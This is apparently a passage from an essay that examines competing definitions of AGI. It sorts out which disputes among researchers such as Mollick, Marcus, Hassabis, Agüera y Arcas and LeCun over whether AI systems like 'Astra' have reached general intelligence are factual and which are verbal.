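| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Does it outperform people at most valuable work? | 59.3% and 41.4% on two work tests, without human scores | Undecided |

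None of these results is clearly positive, and several reflect missing evidence rather than failure. The evidence no more supports saying that Astra has failed the psychometric definition than saying that it has passed.

Stating the definition first makes a claim of machine intelligence much easier to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, so a system could meet it and still fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. But because he states his definition, readers can dispute his verdict by finding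 computer tasks on which experts do better or worse than he thinks.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

To find out whether a dispute is about facts or words, one can imagine both sides watching the same system for a year and agreeing on everything it does. If they would still disagree about whether it is intelligent, they are using the word differently.

Marcus's dispute with Brockman is partly factual. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where someone can verify the answer. A trial on a few hundred open-ended tasks could prove him wrong. Whether failing them would rule out AGI depends on how AGI is defined.

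Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also raises both kinds of question. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and considers continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning unsolved. Researchers can test whether a system keeps what it learned last week, but not whether a system that forgets it deserves to be called generally intelligent.

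#### The case that AGI arrived earlier

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before the announcements of 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that it was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, as DeepMind's levels do. He regards the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity.

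People are a poor precedent for treating language and reasoning as inseparable, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly. Researchers could test this claim by disabling parts of a network and measuring which abilities disappear.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, similarly argued in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not mastery of everything, which no person has. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a single failure as decisive. It is less convincing when the system lacks the ability to learn. A person who knows no chemistry can usually take a course, but a system that can't store new memories may be unable to fill its other gaps.

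Two pioneers of AGI research whom Musser interviewed disagree with Agüera y Arcas. Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet, which in effect defines intelligence by efficiency. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Being able to do whatever a capable researcher can do would satisfy many definitions of human-level ability, so Goertzel's objection, which is based on one user's impression, holds only if intelligence also requires originality.

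#### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a public exchange with Hassabis in December 2025 that even human intelligence is highly specialised rather than general. In his view, our intelligence seems general to us only because we cannot think of the problems it is unsuited to. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

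Arithmetic supports LeCun's premise. Fifty yes-or-no facts have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible combinations, so recording an arbitrary rule that assigns yes or no to each takes about 10¹⁵ bits. Choi estimates the size of a human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so a brain could not store most of these rules. A person with enough paper could write one down and look up the answers, which is closer to what Hassabis means by "in principle", though this again raises the boundary question of whether the paper is part of the system.

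LeCun and Hassabis could agree on all of this and still use "general" differently, and LeCun described their disagreement as largely about vocabulary. The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle the disagreement, because they concern performance averaged over every possible problem, and Hassabis claims only that people can learn an enormous range of the problems they might meet. How wide that range is and how much of it a given machine can learn are factual questions, which we can't answer by choosing a definition.

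LeCun's later objection to Elon Musk has more factual content. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that on 22 November 2026 Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced with Claude. LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was responding to mathematics and LeCun to driving, so each could be right about his own example. LeCun's comparison also leaves out the 17 years that the teenager spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. A fair comparison of learning efficiency would count both those years and the car's earlier training.
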